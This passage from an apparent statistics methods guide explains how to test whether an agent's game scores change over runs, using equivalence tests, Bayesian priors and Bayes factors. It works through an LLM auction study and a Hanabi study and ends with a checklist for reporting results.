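Experimenters need an equivalence test to show that a change is too small to matter. *REACT to NHST* (2023) explains that statisticians developed these tests to check whether two drugs work the same way in the body. An equivalence test assumes that the effect is large enough to matter and looks for evidence against that assumption, whereas an ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no effect.

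The standard method uses two one-sided tests. In the case with 40 runs, the average slope is 0.2 and its standard error is 0.35:

1. Test whether the true slope could be −1 or lower. The estimate is 1.2 above −1, or 3.4 standard errors.
2. Test whether the true slope could be 1 or higher. The estimate is 0.8 below 1, or 2.3 standard errors.
3. Compare both distances with the one-sided 5 percent multiplier, which is 1.68 for 40 runs. Both are larger, so any change is too small to matter.

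Running both tests gives the same answer as checking whether the 90 percent interval lies between −1 and 1. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows 5 percent on one side. The true slope can't be below −1 and above 1 at once, so the risk of wrongly dismissing a change that matters is still at most 5 percent.

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing* (2019) distinguishes four outcomes, depending on which of the two tests succeed. The five run slopes rule out a decline of 1 point per game or more (p = 0.013) but not an improvement of that size, so only one of the tests succeeds. An undecided result like this can still be useful, for instance to a team that mainly wants to know whether memory does harm.

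The equivalence test alone can't detect improvement because, as *REACT to NHST* points out, it either finds no practical effect or reaches no conclusion. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) therefore combines the equivalence test with an ordinary test against zero and keeps "inconclusive" as a separate result, much like the rule above.

Showing that an agent doesn't learn takes many runs. If the true slope is exactly zero, an experiment needs about 43 runs of ten games for an 80 percent chance of showing that any change is below 1 point per game. With fewer than 16 runs, the 90 percent interval is typically wider than the range from −1 to 1. Experiments with three to ten runs can therefore hardly ever show this unless the scores vary less or the smallest slope that matters is much larger.

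Experimenters must choose the smallest slope that matters before they see the results, as *baymedr* (2019), a paper on software for such tests, also stresses. Otherwise, a team with the five run slopes could see that the 90 percent interval ends at 2.9, decide that only slopes above 3 matter, and report no meaningful change, even though a slope of 2.9 is a rise of 26 points over ten games. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops special tests for limits chosen after seeing the data, but the standard test does not account for this choice.

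### An auction study that found no trend

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* found no trend over 15 rounds of auctions, but this result leaves much undecided. The bidders were all GPT-4o and could read the results of earlier rounds. The study measured how far their bids were from the theoretically best bids, so learning would appear as a falling error. The paper describes the errors as remarkably stable.

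In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the average error rose from 0.128 in the first five rounds to 0.145 in the last five. Neither this change (p = 0.33) nor the slope (p = 0.37) was significant. If the test compared five round averages with five others, its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.016 for the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval would then run from a 16 percent decrease in error to a 42 percent increase. An equivalence test would show stability only if changes of up to about 36 percent were considered too small to matter, so "remarkably stable" is too strong a description of these auctions.

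In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, the average error was 0.252 in both periods and the slope had a p-value of 0.99. The estimated trend was therefore almost exactly zero, but the high p-value doesn't mean that the estimate was precise. With 15 rounds, a regression can exclude a total change only if it is larger than about 1.8 times the typical distance of a round's average from the fitted line. The paper doesn't report that distance. If it was the same as in the second-price auctions, the data exclude changes of more than about 18 percent in either direction. If it was larger in proportion to the larger errors, the data exclude only changes of more than about a third.

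These calculations treat the rounds as independent, although the bidders could read the history, so the true uncertainty may be greater. The results do make a large improvement unlikely, and the study used them only to support running its main experiments as single auctions. But the study didn't define in advance how large a change would matter, so its data can't rule out meaningful learning.

### A small positive slope in Hanabi

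In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate and see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) studied how much players read into a hint beyond its literal meaning. They calculated how often played cards should fail given only the literal hints and the visible cards, then subtracted how often they actually failed. In games between people, this gap was 26 percentage points.

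The team also checked whether the gap grew with experience, using 415 results from the twenty players who had completed at least ten games each. A Bayesian model with a separate starting level and slope for each player estimated an average increase of 0.18 percentage points per game (95 percent interval 0.006 to 0.39), or 1.6 points over ten games. The probability that the slope was positive was 98 percent.

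By the rule above, this barely counts as an increase. Fukushima and colleagues call the result descriptive, for two reasons. The number of cards a person plays in a game depends on how earlier plays turned out, so the average gap per game can differ from zero even when there is no learning and the hints have no hidden meaning. The analysis also includes only completed games, and whether a game is completed may depend on how well it went.

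The players were often each other's partners, so their results weren't independent, but the model treats each player's slope as separate. When the team grouped players linked by shared games, the interval for the overall gap of 26 points became 40 percent wider. The slope's interval would include zero if it were only 5 percent wider. Even a definite increase in the gap wouldn't prove that people played better, because the gap also grows when players choose riskier cards and fail no more often.

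The team reported no slope for people playing with AI partners. The data came from only ten people, and the software gave 15 warnings, called divergent transitions, that it might not have explored all plausible values properly. The team had decided to report a fit only if there were no such warnings. Withholding the slope was right, because readers could easily mistake a number from a failed calculation for a finding.

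### Probabilities or intervals

The Hanabi study gives a probability that the slope is positive, which is what most readers want to know. A t interval doesn't provide this, because its 95 percent applies to the method and not to any single interval. Patra and Jha explain that assigning a probability to the slope requires a prior, as the Bayesian interval for win rates did.

With only a few runs, the prior can change the conclusion. The five runs have an average slope of 1.4, and its true standard error, used here to keep the calculation simple, is 0.98. One analyst uses a flat prior, which treats all slopes as equally plausible. Another expects most agents to learn little and uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

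| Prior | Slope above 0 | Slope above 1 | Slope between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 92% | 66% | 34% |
| Centred on zero | 84% | 34% | 65% |

The first analyst concludes that the agent probably improved by a meaningful amount, and the second concludes that it probably didn't. Both calculations are correct. The agent learned nothing, and the 92 percent is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because with a flat prior, about 8 percent of experiments with an agent that learns nothing give a probability of a positive slope at least that high.

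Bayes factors can partly separate the evidence from the prior. A Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and *baymedr* calculates it for equivalence tests. The second analyst's prior already gave a 68 percent probability to slopes between −1 and 1, and the data lowered this only to 65 percent. The Bayes factor for a slope in that range is 0.87, close to 1, so the five runs provide almost no evidence either way, which is the Bayesian counterpart of "undecided". The Bayes factor still depends on how the prior spreads its probability within each hypothesis.

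Bayes factors also show how weak a barely significant result can be. Patra and Jha report that under a wide range of assumptions, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 2.5 to 1 in favour of an effect, and a p-value of 0.005 to at most 14 to 1.

Bayesian analysis is most useful when a team has to act on the result. The team can use it to weigh the probability of a meaningful improvement against the cost of adding memory, and earlier experiments with similar agents can provide a reasonable prior. The analysis needs a stated prior, a model that fits the data, and a check that the calculation worked. With few runs, it also needs a sensible prior for how much the runs vary.

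Intervals and tests need no prior, so sceptics and enthusiasts can accept the same result. They also limit false alarms to a known rate, but only if the experimenters follow a fixed plan and report the result whatever it is. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 medical trials. Among trials with p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, "95 percent" intervals contained the true effect only about 90 percent of the time, because selecting significant results favours overestimates. Adding runs until a result looks good can also produce false positives with Bayesian methods, since their protection depends on the prior and the hypotheses.

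For three to ten runs, the t interval over run slopes is the better main result because readers don't have to agree on a prior to use it. A Bayesian probability is a useful addition if the report states the prior and shows how the probability changes under another reasonable prior.

### What to report

Readers can check a verdict if the report includes:

- the learning curve of every run, drawn behind the average
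- the number of runs started and finished, and the number of games in each
- the type of interval on the plot, such as a pointwise 95 percent t interval
- the average slope with its interval, and the slope of each run
- the same results for the no-memory control, and the difference between the two
- the choices made before the first game, including the smallest slope that matters, the number of runs and the main measure.

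Publishing the plan in advance makes the last item credible. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of psychology papers in which 96 percent of standard articles reported a positive result for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of articles that journals had accepted before the results were known. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from selective reporting, but a gap that large is a good reason to settle the plan early.

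The four cases in the first table could be reported like this:

- **Improvement:** "The agent improved by 4.2 points per game (95 percent t interval 1.5 to 6.9, five runs), which is more than the 1 point per game we had chosen as the smallest slope that matters."
- **Decline:** "The agent's scores fell by 4.0 points per game (95 percent t interval 1.3 to 6.7, five runs)."
- **Too small to matter:** "Any change was smaller than 1 point per game in either direction (average slope 0.2, 90 percent t interval −0.4 to 0.8, 40 runs)."
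- **Undecided:** "Five runs were too few to tell whether the agent learned. The average slope was 1.4 points per game (95 percent t interval −0.5 to 3.3), which is compatible with anything from a fall of 5 points over ten games to a rise of 30."
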